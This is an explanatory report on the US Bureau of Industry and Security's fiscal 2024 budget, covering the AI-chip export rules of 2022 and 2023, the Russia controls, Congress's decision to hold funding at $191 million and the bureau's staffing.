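# The fiscal year 2024 appropriation for the US Bureau of Industry and Security

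## What does the Bureau of Industry and Security do, and how did the AI-chip controls add to its work?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. These exports range from firearms and marine toxins to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each year Congress allows BIS to spend up to a set amount, called an appropriation, in the bill that funds Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies (the CJS bill). For fiscal year 2024 (FY2024), which ran from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024, the Biden administration asked for $222.416 million and Congress provided $191 million, the same as the year before. By then BIS had issued two sets of controls on AI chips, in October 2022 and October 2023, and was also administering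 many new restrictions on trade with Russia.

### The three activities

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations, which specify which items need a licence for which destinations. Its budget has three parts, called activities. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2024 President’s Budget Request*, sent to Congress in March 2023, lists 583 positions across the three activities for FY2023.

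Export Administration, with 216 positions, writes the rules and decides licence applications. Its staff also study whether particular imports harm national security, help review foreign takeovers of US companies, and represent the United States in four international groups that keep common control lists.

Export Enforcement is the largest activity, with 247 positions. It employs special agents with law-enforcement powers, analysts who screen buyers and trade data, and export control officers posted abroad to inspect exported goods and work with local authorities. One of its offices polices US companies' participation in foreign boycotts, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel.

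The other 120 positions belong to Management and Policy Coordination, which covers the bureau's leadership and central administration. It also includes the program that reviews information and communications technology and services (ICTS). This program investigates technology from foreign adversaries that people and companies use in the United States, and it can recommend that the Secretary of Commerce prohibit a transaction. ICTS work is separate from export controls, so its funding does not pay for licensing officers or export agents.

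### One chip's path through the bureau

A US company that wants to sell a processor for AI data centres to a buyer in China first has to classify the chip by finding the entry on the Commerce Control List that matches its technical specifications. Since October 2022, advanced AI chips have fallen under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. A company that is unsure can ask BIS for a classification, and Export Administration's engineers then compare the chip with the entry.

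If the chip falls under 3A090, the company applies for a licence. Licensing is the biggest program in Export Administration. Officers and engineers examine the item, the buyer and the declared use. Analysts from Export Enforcement search intelligence, trade records and public sources for signs that the buyer might pass the goods on, and an officer abroad may visit the buyer before BIS decides. Other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, give their views. Contested cases go to an interagency Operating Committee and then to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.

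Few licence applications reach the Operating Committee, and fewer go beyond it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that in FY2022 it processed 40,765 applications in an average of 40 days; 446 went to the committee, and 33 of the committee's decisions went on to the next level. Most of the work is therefore routine review by officers and engineers. BIS approved 87.2 per cent of that year's applications, returned 10.8 per cent without action and denied 1.9 per cent. Applications to export AI chips to China are much less likely to be approved, because the October 2022 rule set a presumption of denial that the applicant has to overcome.

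If BIS grants the licence, the company ships the chip, and US customs sends BIS monthly data on licensed exports. An export control officer may later carry out an end-use check, visiting the buyer to confirm that the chip is where it should be and serves the declared purpose. In China, these checks depend on the government's cooperation. Axelrod (2023), then head of Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* that Beijing had allowed no checks for more than two years before BIS changed its policy on 7 October 2022. Under the new policy, if a government does not allow a check within 60 days, BIS may place the company on its Unverified List, and after 60 more days on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive some or all US items. In the year after the change, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China.

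Refusing a licence doesn't end the work either. A buyer who cannot get a chip openly may order it through a front company in a third country, without any licence application for BIS to review. Analysts then have to find the transaction in shipping data, bank reports or tips, and agents have to build a case that the Justice Department can prosecute or that BIS can punish with a fine or a ban on exporting. For example, one indictment that Axelrod cited alleges that an Iranian importer of electrical cables and connectors paid a US supplier through front companies in China and Malaysia, had the goods sent to Hong Kong, and diverted them to Iran.

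### The October 2022 rule

BIS issued the first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. Its stated purpose was to keep China from using advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. Kendler, who ran Export Administration, described a broader aim in a public briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). She said the United States had previously tried to stay a certain distance ahead in such technologies and would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

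The rule covered chips, supercomputers and the means of making chips, each with its own technical line.

| What the rule covered | Threshold |
|---|---|
| AI chips (entry 3A090) | Processing performance of 4800 or more, and a transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more |
| Supercomputers in or for China | 100 petaflops or more at 64-bit precision, or 200 or more at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less |
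| Factories for logic chips | Non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres, or below |
| Factories for DRAM (working memory) | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| Factories for NAND (flash storage) | 128 layers or more |

The figure of 4800 is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip reaches 4800 with 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, or 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical maximum, with every processing element running at once. The transfer rate measures how fast the chip can exchange data with neighbouring chips, excluding traffic with volatile memory. It matters because large AI systems spread their work over many chips. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second.

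For chipmaking, BIS required a licence for certain advanced manufacturing equipment. It also required one for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help make chips at a Chinese factory above the thresholds. Items for building chipmaking equipment in China also needed a licence. Support by "U.S. persons", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents and US companies, needed one even when the goods were wholly foreign.

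Two new "foreign direct product" rules extended the controls to goods made in other countries with specified US technology or software, or in plants that depend on them. BIS also widened an existing rule of this kind for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It made these changes because many supercomputer parts based on US technology come from factories outside the United States.

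The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 1,700 more licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them from the controls on advanced chips and the computers containing them. That would be an increase of about 4 per cent over the 40,765 applications in FY2022. The forecast covered only licence applications, not the bureau's other work.

BIS also had to answer companies' questions about the controls. It received more than 100 before Kendler's briefing and undertook to publish written answers on a rolling basis while it gathered formal comments on the rule. Some of the definitions were almost certain to prompt more questions. An exporter might know from public reports that a Chinese customer was building a 100-petaflop machine but not know how much space it filled, and Kendler advised exporters in that position to ask BIS. The factory controls also applied where an exporter did not know how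 advanced a plant's production was, which pushed exporters to apply for licences when they were unsure. To ease the transition, BIS had issued a temporary general licence for companies that had chips tested or assembled in China for customers elsewhere. When it expired in April 2023, those companies had to apply for licences individually.

Under the AI-chip controls, agents and analysts might now have a case that depended on what a customer's factory could produce, or on whether a chip made abroad was made using US software. Much of the evidence for either is outside the United States.

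### The October 2023 rule

BIS revised the chip test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first version's weakness was that a chip had to meet both conditions to fall under 3A090. A processor with a performance of 4800 and a transfer rate of 599 gigabytes per second was therefore not covered. Neither was a smaller chip with a performance below 4800, even though a buyer could combine enough of them to match a restricted one. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the changes as a response to this second workaround.

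The new rule dropped the transfer rate. According to the National Law Review, a chip was now controlled if it crossed either the 2022 performance threshold or a new threshold for "performance density". BIS renamed the performance measure "total processing performance" and gave a clearer formula for it. Density is that performance relative to the chip's area. If a manufacturer cuts a restricted design in half, each half has half the performance but the same density, so a density test can still catch the halves. BIS also exempted some chips that are not for data centres, including certain high-end gaming chips.

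The licence requirement, which in 2022 had applied to China, now applied to countries in three groups under US regulations: D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (countries that raise missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China).

These terms created more work for the bureau's engineers, licensing officers and agents. Engineers had to reclassify chips that the first rule had let through, calculate their density and decide which products were meant for data centres. Licensing officers had to assess buyers in many more countries, and often had to consider whether the chips would stay there. Agents had more places to monitor, but they also had a clearer legal basis for stopping diversion, because an unlicensed sale to a middleman in one of the added countries could now be a violation in itself.

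According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule restores the licence requirement for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export.

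### Russia and the other duties

Controls on Russia were a bigger new task for the bureau in these years than AI chips. From 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS required licences for exports to Russia and Belarus, from listed technology to luxury goods, under a general policy of denying applications. It wrote two more foreign direct product rules for these controls and added more than 280 organisations to the Entity List. In FY2023 it issued a further 15 rules against Russia, Belarus and Iran, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

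Export Enforcement did much of this work. By the time of the budget request, its staff had contacted US companies more than 700 times about Russia and had detained or seized 357 shipments worth over $165 million. They traced US parts in Iranian drones recovered from the battlefield, and Axelrod reported that they had reviewed more than 500 bank reports of suspected evasion involving Russia, nearly a fifth of which led to some action. The officers abroad who checked on Chinese buyers also looked for goods reaching Russia through third countries. Russia probably took up more enforcement time in 2022 and 2023 than AI chips did, judging by the number of cases BIS reported rather than by hours worked.

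Export Administration also had other duties competing for its staff's time. In FY2022 it processed about 71,000 requests from importers for relief from the steel and aluminium tariffs, far more than all its licence applications, and reviewed 464 filings on foreign investment, the most in any year to that point. The 1,700 chip applications added little to the number of cases, but they required engineers with specialised knowledge, whose work tariff clerks could not easily do.

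### From request to appropriation

A budget request has no legal force. The President sends it to Congress, where the House and Senate appropriations committees each draft a CJS bill and explain their figures in a report. The two chambers then agree on one text, which becomes law when the President signs it. If the fiscal year starts before they finish, Congress usually passes a stopgap that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level. The administration sent its FY2024 request in March 2023, five months after the first chip rule and before the second was issued. President Biden signed the act in March 2024, several months after the second rule took effect.

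## How much did the administration request, and what did Congress provide?

The administration asked for $31.416 million more than the $191 million BIS had received in FY2023. Congress provided $191 million again, 14.1 per cent less than the request. Because pay and other costs were rising, this was also about 8.1 per cent less than what BIS said its existing work would cost in FY2024.

| | Appropriation | Positions |
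|---|---|---|
| FY2022 actual | $141.0 million | 392 |
| FY2023 enacted | $191.0 million | 583 |
| FY2024 request | $222.416 million | 587 |
| FY2024 enacted | $191.0 million | 585 |

The first three rows come from the FY2024 request by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the last comes from its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). A position is a post that BIS plans to fill, and it may stay vacant for part of the year.

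### Where the FY2023 increase went

BIS's budget had grown by $50 million, or 35 per cent, in FY2023. About half of the increase went to the ICTS program rather than to export controls. Management and Policy Coordination, the budget activity that includes the program, grew from $5.184 million and 20 positions to $30.857 million and 120 positions.

The ICTS program probably accounted for nearly all of that rise, though the FY2024 request does not give its exact share. BIS reclassified ICTS as defence-related for FY2024 and listed $36.183 million of defence-related spending under Management and Policy Coordination, where it had previously listed none. Subtracting the $8.543 million that BIS wanted to add to the program leaves about $27.6 million for its existing work. The activity's other functions would then cost about $5.7 million, close to what the whole activity had cost in FY2022.

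Funding for licensing and enforcement grew about half as fast as the bureau's total funding. Export Administration gained $10.860 million and 36 positions, and Export Enforcement gained $13.467 million and 55 positions. Together they had 18 per cent more money than in FY2022.

### What the administration wanted to add

The proposed increase for FY2024 consisted of $16.866 million in adjustments to base, which cover rising costs for existing work, and $14.55 million in program increases, which pay for new or expanded work.

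| Part of the $31.416 million | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises for 2023 and 2024 | Adjustment to base | $5.510 million |
| Full-year cost of positions funded for part of FY2023 | Adjustment to base | $5.461 million |
| Commerce Department shared services | Adjustment to base | $5.163 million |
| All other cost changes, net | Adjustment to base | $0.732 million |
| ICTS program | Program increase | $8.543 million |
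| Data systems | Program increase | $6.007 million |

Most of the pay line was for an estimated 5.2 per cent federal pay rise in 2024. The full-year line arose because BIS had budgeted for many of its new staff to start partway through FY2023, and someone hired halfway through one fiscal year costs twice as much in the next. The Commerce Department provides the shared services, which include some cybersecurity, to its bureaus and charges them through a common fund. The remaining lines were small and included $632,000 for rent and $139,000 for the operations of export control officers abroad, partly offset by savings on telecommunications and other central services.

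BIS added these adjustments to its FY2023 budget to reach a base of $207.866 million. Congress provided $191 million, which was $16.866 million, or 8.1 per cent, below that base. This shortfall is the nearest available figure to a cut in real terms, but it also includes the cost of employing new staff for their first full year. BIS expected its 583 positions to provide 583 staff-years of work in FY2024, up from 554 in FY2023. Without that full-year cost, the shortfall is $11.405 million, or 5.6 per cent. The 8.1 per cent figure is the better measure of whether BIS could afford the workforce that Congress had already funded, while the 5.6 per cent figure better measures how much rising costs reduced what $191 million could buy.

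The program increases contained little for the chip controls. None of the ICTS money was for new positions. About half, $4.270 million, was for outside contractors, $2.656 million was for goods and services from other federal agencies, and $1.282 million was for rent. BIS wanted to buy commercial data on technology supply chains and hire industry experts to help monitor them.

The data funding was more relevant to export controls. BIS said it needed to exchange information with its partners on licence applications and possible violators, and to protect sensitive data from foreign adversaries. It described its existing standards and technologies as "Y2K-era". Without the funding, it expected delays in meeting legal and executive requirements for managing data. This was the only program increase that included new staff, with two positions in Export Administration and two in Export Enforcement.

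Neither increase included a block of new enforcement agents. The full request would have raised Export Enforcement from 247 positions in FY2023 to 249. Licensing and enforcement would together have gained about $20.2 million, with $14.4 million for the rising cost of their existing work and $5.8 million for data systems. The main consequence of the flat budget for the chip controls was therefore that BIS had less money to pay for the staff it already had or was still hiring.

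### From the Senate bill to the final act

The $191 million figure appeared in the first bill from either chamber and did not change afterwards. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its CJS bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2321* (2023), on 13 July 2023. The House subcommittee for the same agencies approved its own version the next day, but the full House committee never took it up. The subcommittee's chairman, Harold Rogers, introduced it in October as the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5893* (2023). Both bills gave BIS $191 million and let $76 million of that remain available until spent.

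A revised House text also kept BIS at $191 million while cutting the Commerce Department as a whole by 13.0 per cent from FY2023, according to *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, by Nathan James of the Congressional Research Service (2024). The final act cut the department by 2.1 per cent. BIS therefore did slightly better than the department, although the administration had requested a larger percentage increase for BIS (16.4 per cent) than for the department (11.8 per cent).

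President Biden signed the U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024), Public Law 118-42, on 9 March 2024, with the CJS bill as one of its divisions. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of that division, *Fiscal Year 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024*, lists BIS at the same $191 million. The two chambers held the figure there for reasons involving that year's spending caps.

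### Stopgap funding and money from earlier years

FY2024 was more than five months old when Biden signed the act. BIS had been operating on stopgap laws, including one dated 17 November 2023, according to The Lobby News' *Further Continuing Appropriations and Other Extensions Act, 2024* (2023). Stopgap text in the legal database Lexaris shows that Congress extended the FY2023 CJS act with some exceptions.

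The stopgaps and the final act funded BIS at about the same yearly rate, so the delay probably did not cost the bureau much money. But until March, BIS could not know whether it would get $191 million, the $222.416 million in the request or something in between, and stopgap laws generally bar agencies from starting new projects. When BIS got its full-year figure, less than seven months of the fiscal year remained.

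BIS also started FY2024 with $10.309 million unspent from earlier years, although its budget request had assumed no such balance. It recovered another $0.892 million from earlier commitments. With these sums it committed $200.253 million in FY2024, about $9.3 million more than its appropriation. That was still $7.6 million, or 3.7 per cent, below the $207.866 million base, so the leftover money covered more than half of the 8.1 per cent shortfall. BIS carried only $1.094 million into FY2025, so it could not do the same again the next year.

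It is unclear whether any of the $10.309 million in leftover money came from emergency funds for Ukraine, because BIS does not identify its source. James puts BIS's FY2022 total at $163.1 million including supplemental money, which is $22.1 million more than its regular appropriation of $141.0 million. The difference was most likely for the response to Russia's invasion, and if so, some of it may still have been usable in FY2024. But the leftover money could also be regular funds from FY2023. BIS's own FY2022 figures leave out the $22.1 million, so any remaining Ukraine money might not appear in its reported balance.

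The supplemental money also changes the comparison between years. Counting it, BIS's budget rose by $27.9 million in FY2023, not $50 million.

### The emergency designation

Unlike either chamber's bill, the final act designated $20 million of BIS's $191 million as emergency funding, which is exempt from statutory spending caps. James lists BIS among the accounts that received emergency funding, which totaled $2 billion across the CJS act. The Senate committee's bill had contained $2.25 billion in emergency funding, but none for BIS.

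The emergency designation made the $20 million depend on a further decision by the President, but it did not add to BIS's budget or assign the bureau a new task. Murray (2024), who then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote in *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* that agencies could use the emergency money only if the President also designated all of it as emergency spending and notified Congress. Biden evidently did so for FY2024, since BIS's later accounts show the full $191 million as available. Without that step, BIS would have had $171 million, 10.5 per cent less than in FY2023.

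### The withholding in March 2025

For FY2025, Congress passed a full-year stopgap instead of new appropriations bills, and President Trump signed it on 15 March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025). The law carried forward the emergency designations from FY2024, including the one on BIS's $20 million, and the condition that the President agree to them.

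On 24 March, Trump (2025) told Congress that he was leaving out 11 of these appropriations, worth nearly $3 billion. He said they were not for real emergencies and came from a "side deal with the Democrats to evade the spending caps". The White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025) includes a memorandum on the decision from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) reported that about $20 million of the blocked money was for BIS. Senator Patty Murray said this would leave the bureau with $171 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says* (2025).

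Two groups of senators objected. Susan Collins, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Murray, its senior Democrat, wrote to Vought on 27 March. Their letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) made a legal argument and did not mention BIS. The disputed clause makes emergency money available only if the President "so designates all such amounts". Collins and Murray argued that he therefore had to accept every designation or none. They said that administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had read the clause that way, and that a President who could choose among the items would in effect have a line-item veto. If the administration disliked particular designations, it could have asked Congress to change them before the law passed.

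Six Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, had written to Vought the day before about BIS in particular. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they called the withholding illegal and said it would impair enforcement. They noted that the administration had added to the bureau's work that same week by putting dozens of organisations on the Entity List, and they asked for any analysis by OMB or the Commerce Department of the effects on national security. They put the loss at 12 per cent of BIS's budget, while Murray put it at 10.5 per cent. The figures are consistent if the senators divided the $20 million by the reduced budget of $171 million instead of the original $191 million.

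Trump had a point about the emergency label, since both chambers had proposed the same $191 million for BIS without any emergency money, which suggests that the $20 million was for ordinary operations. Whether he could reject some designations and accept others is a separate question, and there the word "all" supports the senators' view that he could not. Even on their reading, he could lawfully have refused every designation, and BIS would still have lost its $20 million. Accepting only some might even have made the approved money unavailable. Collins and Murray warned that the decision cast doubt on that money, including $8 billion in housing assistance.

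It is unclear whether BIS eventually received the $20 million. In its FY2026 request, published in June 2025, the bureau compared its plans with FY2024 and gave no figures for FY2025. By then the administration was asking Congress to raise the bureau's budget to $303 million.

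## What reasons did Congress give?

Congress gave no specific reason for refusing BIS the increase, but the House and Senate appropriations committees did explain why they were holding down spending across the whole CJS bill. The House committee wanted a smaller government, and the Senate committee cited new legal limits on spending.

### The final statement

With a final appropriations act, Congress issues a joint explanatory statement telling agencies how it expects them to use the money. The statement Murray submitted for FY2024 gives BIS's total in one sentence, followed by six short instructions. It does not mention the administration's request.

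Two of these required reports to the appropriations committees. BIS had 90 days to report on the resources it needed for its China-related work, and 180 days to produce a strategy for getting allies to make binding commitments on technology controls. Congress also encouraged BIS to identify emerging technologies that need controls and to keep working with Congress on reviving American manufacturing. It told BIS to involve the Commerce Department's export assistance centres when teaching smaller exporters the rules. It also expressed support for the ICTS program's work but did not fund the requested increase.

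The negotiators gave the Senate committee's report the same weight as their own statement, except where the two conflicted. They did not do this for the House committee's explanation of its bill, so that committee's instructions to BIS counted only where the negotiators' statement repeated them.

### What the two committees wrote

The fullest account of the House's reasons is in the House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, which accompanied H.R. 5893. The committee wrote that it wanted to shrink the federal government and reverse its "out-of-control growth". It proposed ending more than 70 programs and offices and freezing or cutting more than 40 accounts.

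The committee presented level funding for BIS as favourable treatment. It proposed returning two other trade agencies, the International Trade Administration and the Office of the US Trade Representative, to their FY2022 budgets, while "sustaining" BIS at its FY2023 level. It said the money would support priority work, including keeping adversaries from using advanced US technology to modernise their militaries.

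The House committee was willing to spend more on competing with China in other ways. It proposed an extra $791 million for the National Science Foundation, citing the need to keep a research advantage over China, and an extra $350 million for NASA, partly to counter China's ambitions in space. The increase it refused BIS was about 4 per cent of the increase it proposed for the science foundation.

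The Senate Appropriations Committee cited the limits in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. Its report on the bill, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), describes "difficult but necessary decisions" to meet them. The committee listed BIS among the trade agencies in which it was making "targeted investments", although it proposed no increase for the bureau.

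The Senate committee told BIS to continue educating exporters, especially small and medium-sized businesses, and said it "fully supports" the budget request's plans for responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It did not explain how BIS should cover the rising cost of the staff who did that work, and its instructions did not mention China or chips.

### The spending caps

The Fiscal Responsibility Act, which ended the 2023 standoff over the federal debt limit, capped annual appropriations. The FY2024 caps were about $886 billion for defence and $704 billion for everything else. The appropriations committees divide these totals among twelve bills, then each bill's share among agencies. More money for BIS therefore had to come from other spending under the caps, unless Congress designated it as emergency funding.

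Congress could soften the caps by cancelling unspent money from earlier years, which counts as a saving. The Senate Appropriations Committee put regular spending in its CJS bill at $12.1 billion below FY2023, but most of that drop came from cancellations. Without them, the bill's funding was 0.2 per cent higher than in FY2023, according to James. In the final act, Congress cancelled $13.7 billion of old money and reduced new funding by 1.4 per cent.

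The $20 million in emergency funding is the clearest sign that the caps affected BIS's budget. That money was exempt from the caps, so only $171 million of the budget counted towards them. The negotiators used the exemption just to keep BIS's budget level.

The caps made it harder to give BIS more, but they do not fully explain the decision, because Congress still chose which agencies would get increases. The $31.416 million increase that BIS sought and did not get was about 0.04 per cent of the $83.5 billion in the final CJS act. Congress gave an extra $127 million to the main research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency. That account included $222.8 million for outside projects that lawmakers had requested, about seven times the increase BIS had sought.

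Most other Commerce agencies did worse than BIS. The table uses James's figures, in millions of dollars. It leaves out the department's central management and the patent office, which is funded by fees.

| | FY2023 | House bill | Senate bill | Final act | Change from FY2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 191.0 | 191.0 | 191.0 | 191.0 | 0% |
| International Trade Administration | 625.0 | 570.0 | 637.0 | 623.0 | −0.3% |
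| Minority Business Development Agency | 70.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 68.3 | −2.5% |
| Economic and Statistical Analysis | 130.0 | 116.0 | 130.0 | 125.0 | −3.8% |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration | 62.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 59.0 | −4.8% |
| Economic Development Administration | 498.0 | 254.5 | 466.0 | 468.0 | −6.0% |
| Census Bureau | 1,485.0 | 1,354.0 | 1,501.0 | 1,382.5 | −6.9% |
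| NIST | 1,627.3 | 1,476.9 | 1,447.8 | 1,460.0 | −10.3% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 6,201.3 | 5,430.6 | 6,506.4 | 6,319.0 | +1.9% |

Only the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration received more than in FY2023, which supports the House committee's claim that it was protecting BIS. However, BIS received 14.1 per cent less than the administration requested, a slightly larger shortfall than the Commerce Department's 12.4 per cent.

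BIS is also the only agency in the table for which the House and Senate proposed the same amount. The negotiators had no difference to settle, which may be why they didn't explain the figure.

### The House committee's complaints

The House committee was dissatisfied with BIS's work as well as wanting to limit spending. It made three complaints about the bureau:

- **Emerging technologies:** Five years after the Export Control Reform Act, BIS had not identified the "emerging and foundational technologies" that the law told it to find, or set suitable controls on them.
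- **China:** BIS was not making effective use of all its tools to keep militarily useful technology from China.
- **Staff:** BIS had too few people tracking and identifying companies of concern.

The final statement dropped all three complaints and softened one of the orders that went with them. The House committee had directed BIS to identify and control emerging technologies, but the final statement only encouraged it to do so. The statement kept the order for a strategy on working with allies but omitted the committee's explanation that Russia was obstructing the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls by consensus.

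The complaint that BIS had too few people to track companies is hard to reconcile with a flat budget, since rising pay and other costs would make any shortage harder to fix. The administration's request included only two new enforcement positions, so it would not have solved the problem either. But the committee did not fund more staff to track companies than the administration had requested, or tell BIS to move staff from other work, though it could have done either.

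One possible explanation is that some members wanted BIS to change before they gave it more money. In December 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said BIS "must institute necessary reforms" before Congress agreed to additional funds, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export control reforms sought by key lawmaker*. Yet his committee's review also found the bureau short of staff and resources, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department’s BIS*. The review proposed letting BIS charge licence fees to help pay for enforcement.

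McCaul's view is weak evidence of why BIS's budget stayed flat. His committee oversees export-control law but does not write appropriations bills, and both chambers' bills had set the $191 million figure months before he spoke. The appropriators did not make extra money conditional on reform, but they did ask BIS to set out what it needed.

### The 90-day report

The final statement kept the House committee's order for a report on the "resources, staffing, and operational capability" that BIS needed to handle entities under China's control. BIS was to cover licensing, review, targeting and enforcement in the report, which was due by 7 June 2024.

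The report does not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether BIS delivered it. Agencies often send such reports to the committees without publishing them, so BIS may still have met the deadline. The report is separate from the review by McCaul's committee.

Later evidence suggests that BIS would have struggled to answer the question well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the bureau's staffing between February 2024 and June 2025. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had not assessed the whole bureau's workload since 2016. BIS estimated its staffing needs one year at a time, as it prepared each budget request.

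The 2016 assessment measured how often staff did each task and how long it took, and recommended how the bureau should grow from FY2018 to FY2022. GAO found no mention of it in BIS's budget requests for those years. BIS officials could not say whether anyone had used it, because the employees who had worked on it had left. If BIS did send Congress a China report in 2024, it probably lacked an up-to-date account of the bureau's workload and staffing needs.

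In the same act that set the FY2024 budget, Congress asked what the China work required, so even a thorough report could have affected only later budgets.

### The case for full funding

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made an early public argument for the full request. He submitted written testimony, *Funding the Bureau of Industry and Security* (Hammond, 2023), to the Senate subcommittee for the CJS bill on 12 May 2023. He argued that BIS's work was growing because the United States was trying to deny China the technology for advanced AI and supercomputing. He warned that this strategy would fail if buyers could smuggle chips or obtain them through third parties and subsidiaries.

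Hammond called the requested increase modest, noting that BIS's whole budget would be less than 1 per cent of the more than $50 billion Congress gave the Commerce Department in 2022 to support the US chip industry. This comparison understates BIS's relative size because it sets one year's budget against a fund meant to last several years, but it does show that Congress was spending far more on domestic chipmaking than on export controls.

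He also suggested that Congress pay for the increase by moving money from Commerce programs that mattered less to national security, or by having the department make savings that auditors had already recommended. Hammond wrote shortly before the Fiscal Responsibility Act became law, but Congress could still have moved money between programs under the act's caps, which limited total spending rather than each agency's share.

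He also wanted Congress to find out what BIS needed. He thought enforcement might require more than 247 people, and asked for assessments by the Commerce Department and GAO. The 90-day report resembles this part of his proposal, but there is no evidence that his testimony led to it.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the best-known appeal in December 2023, at a defence conference in California, while Congress was still negotiating the budget. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) quotes her comparing her "$200 million budget" for BIS to the cost of a few fighter jets. She also said members of both parties constantly called to ask why she was not controlling more AI technology and semiconductors, according to The Washington Times (2023). Her point was that Congress wanted stricter controls without paying for the staff to run them.

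Raimondo told a reporter that BIS had twice as many licence requests as a decade earlier but "the same number of people doing the work", according to Defense News' *Commerce Dept needs funding to match China challenge, Raimondo says* (2023). She did not say how much money BIS should get. Two former defence officials told the same outlet that Commerce sometimes brought in Pentagon experts because it was short of its own.

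In a letter dated 6 February 2024, four Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown, Robert Menendez, Mark Warner and Jack Reed, asked President Biden to include a significant increase for export controls in his FY2025 request (Senate Banking Committee, 2024). They wanted BIS to have more capacity to detect evasion networks, evaluate new technologies, work with allies and measure whether its controls were effective. Congress had not yet passed the FY2024 bill, but the senators did not ask for more money in it.

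### Was the budget the same as a decade earlier?

Raimondo also told the conference that BIS had "the same budget today as it did a decade ago", and the four senators repeated this incorrect claim. James's figures show that BIS's funding rose 88 per cent, from $101.5 million in FY2014 to $191 million in FY2023.

The claim is still wrong after adjusting for inflation. GAO calculated that BIS's budget grew by 104 per cent between FY2013 and FY2024, or 52 per cent after inflation. The FY2013 budget was unusually low because Congress had taken back $8.2 million of that year's money. But even without the roughly $27.6 million for the ICTS program's existing work, the FY2024 budget was more than a quarter larger than the FY2013 budget in real terms.

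Raimondo's statement about staff was more accurate, at least for licensing. Export Administration had 217 positions in FY2013 and 218 in FY2024. But Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, and BIS as a whole grew from 403 to 585. More than half of the positions BIS added were for the ICTS program.

The stronger argument for more money was therefore that BIS had barely more licensing positions than a decade earlier, despite the new controls on chips and Russia. Raimondo's claim that the whole budget had not grown made the case easier to dismiss, because Congress had given BIS a large increase only a year before. That increase may have made appropriators less willing to add more in FY2024, although neither committee gave it as a reason.

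## Did the flat budget weaken enforcement?

The flat budget probably weakened enforcement a little. It did not cover the full cost of the workforce Congress had already approved, and it included no extra money for new data systems. But BIS still spent slightly more on enforcement in FY2024 than in FY2023 and filled many vacant posts. Most of the problems that investigators found in 2024 were older than that year's budget.

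### What BIS did with the money

Congress funded 585 positions at BIS in FY2023, but employees provided only 415 staff-years of work, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request*. More than half of the gap was in Management and Policy Coordination, where the ICTS program was still hiring. GAO found that 52 positions, or about 9 per cent, were vacant by the end of FY2024.

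| | Positions | Staff-years, FY2023 | Posts filled, end of FY2024 | Spending, FY2023 | Spending, FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 218 | 191 | 204 | $74.6 million | $78.2 million |
| Export Enforcement | 247 | 203 | 228 | $87.8 million | $90.9 million |
| Management and Policy Coordination | 120 | 21 | 101 | $25.6 million | $31.2 million |
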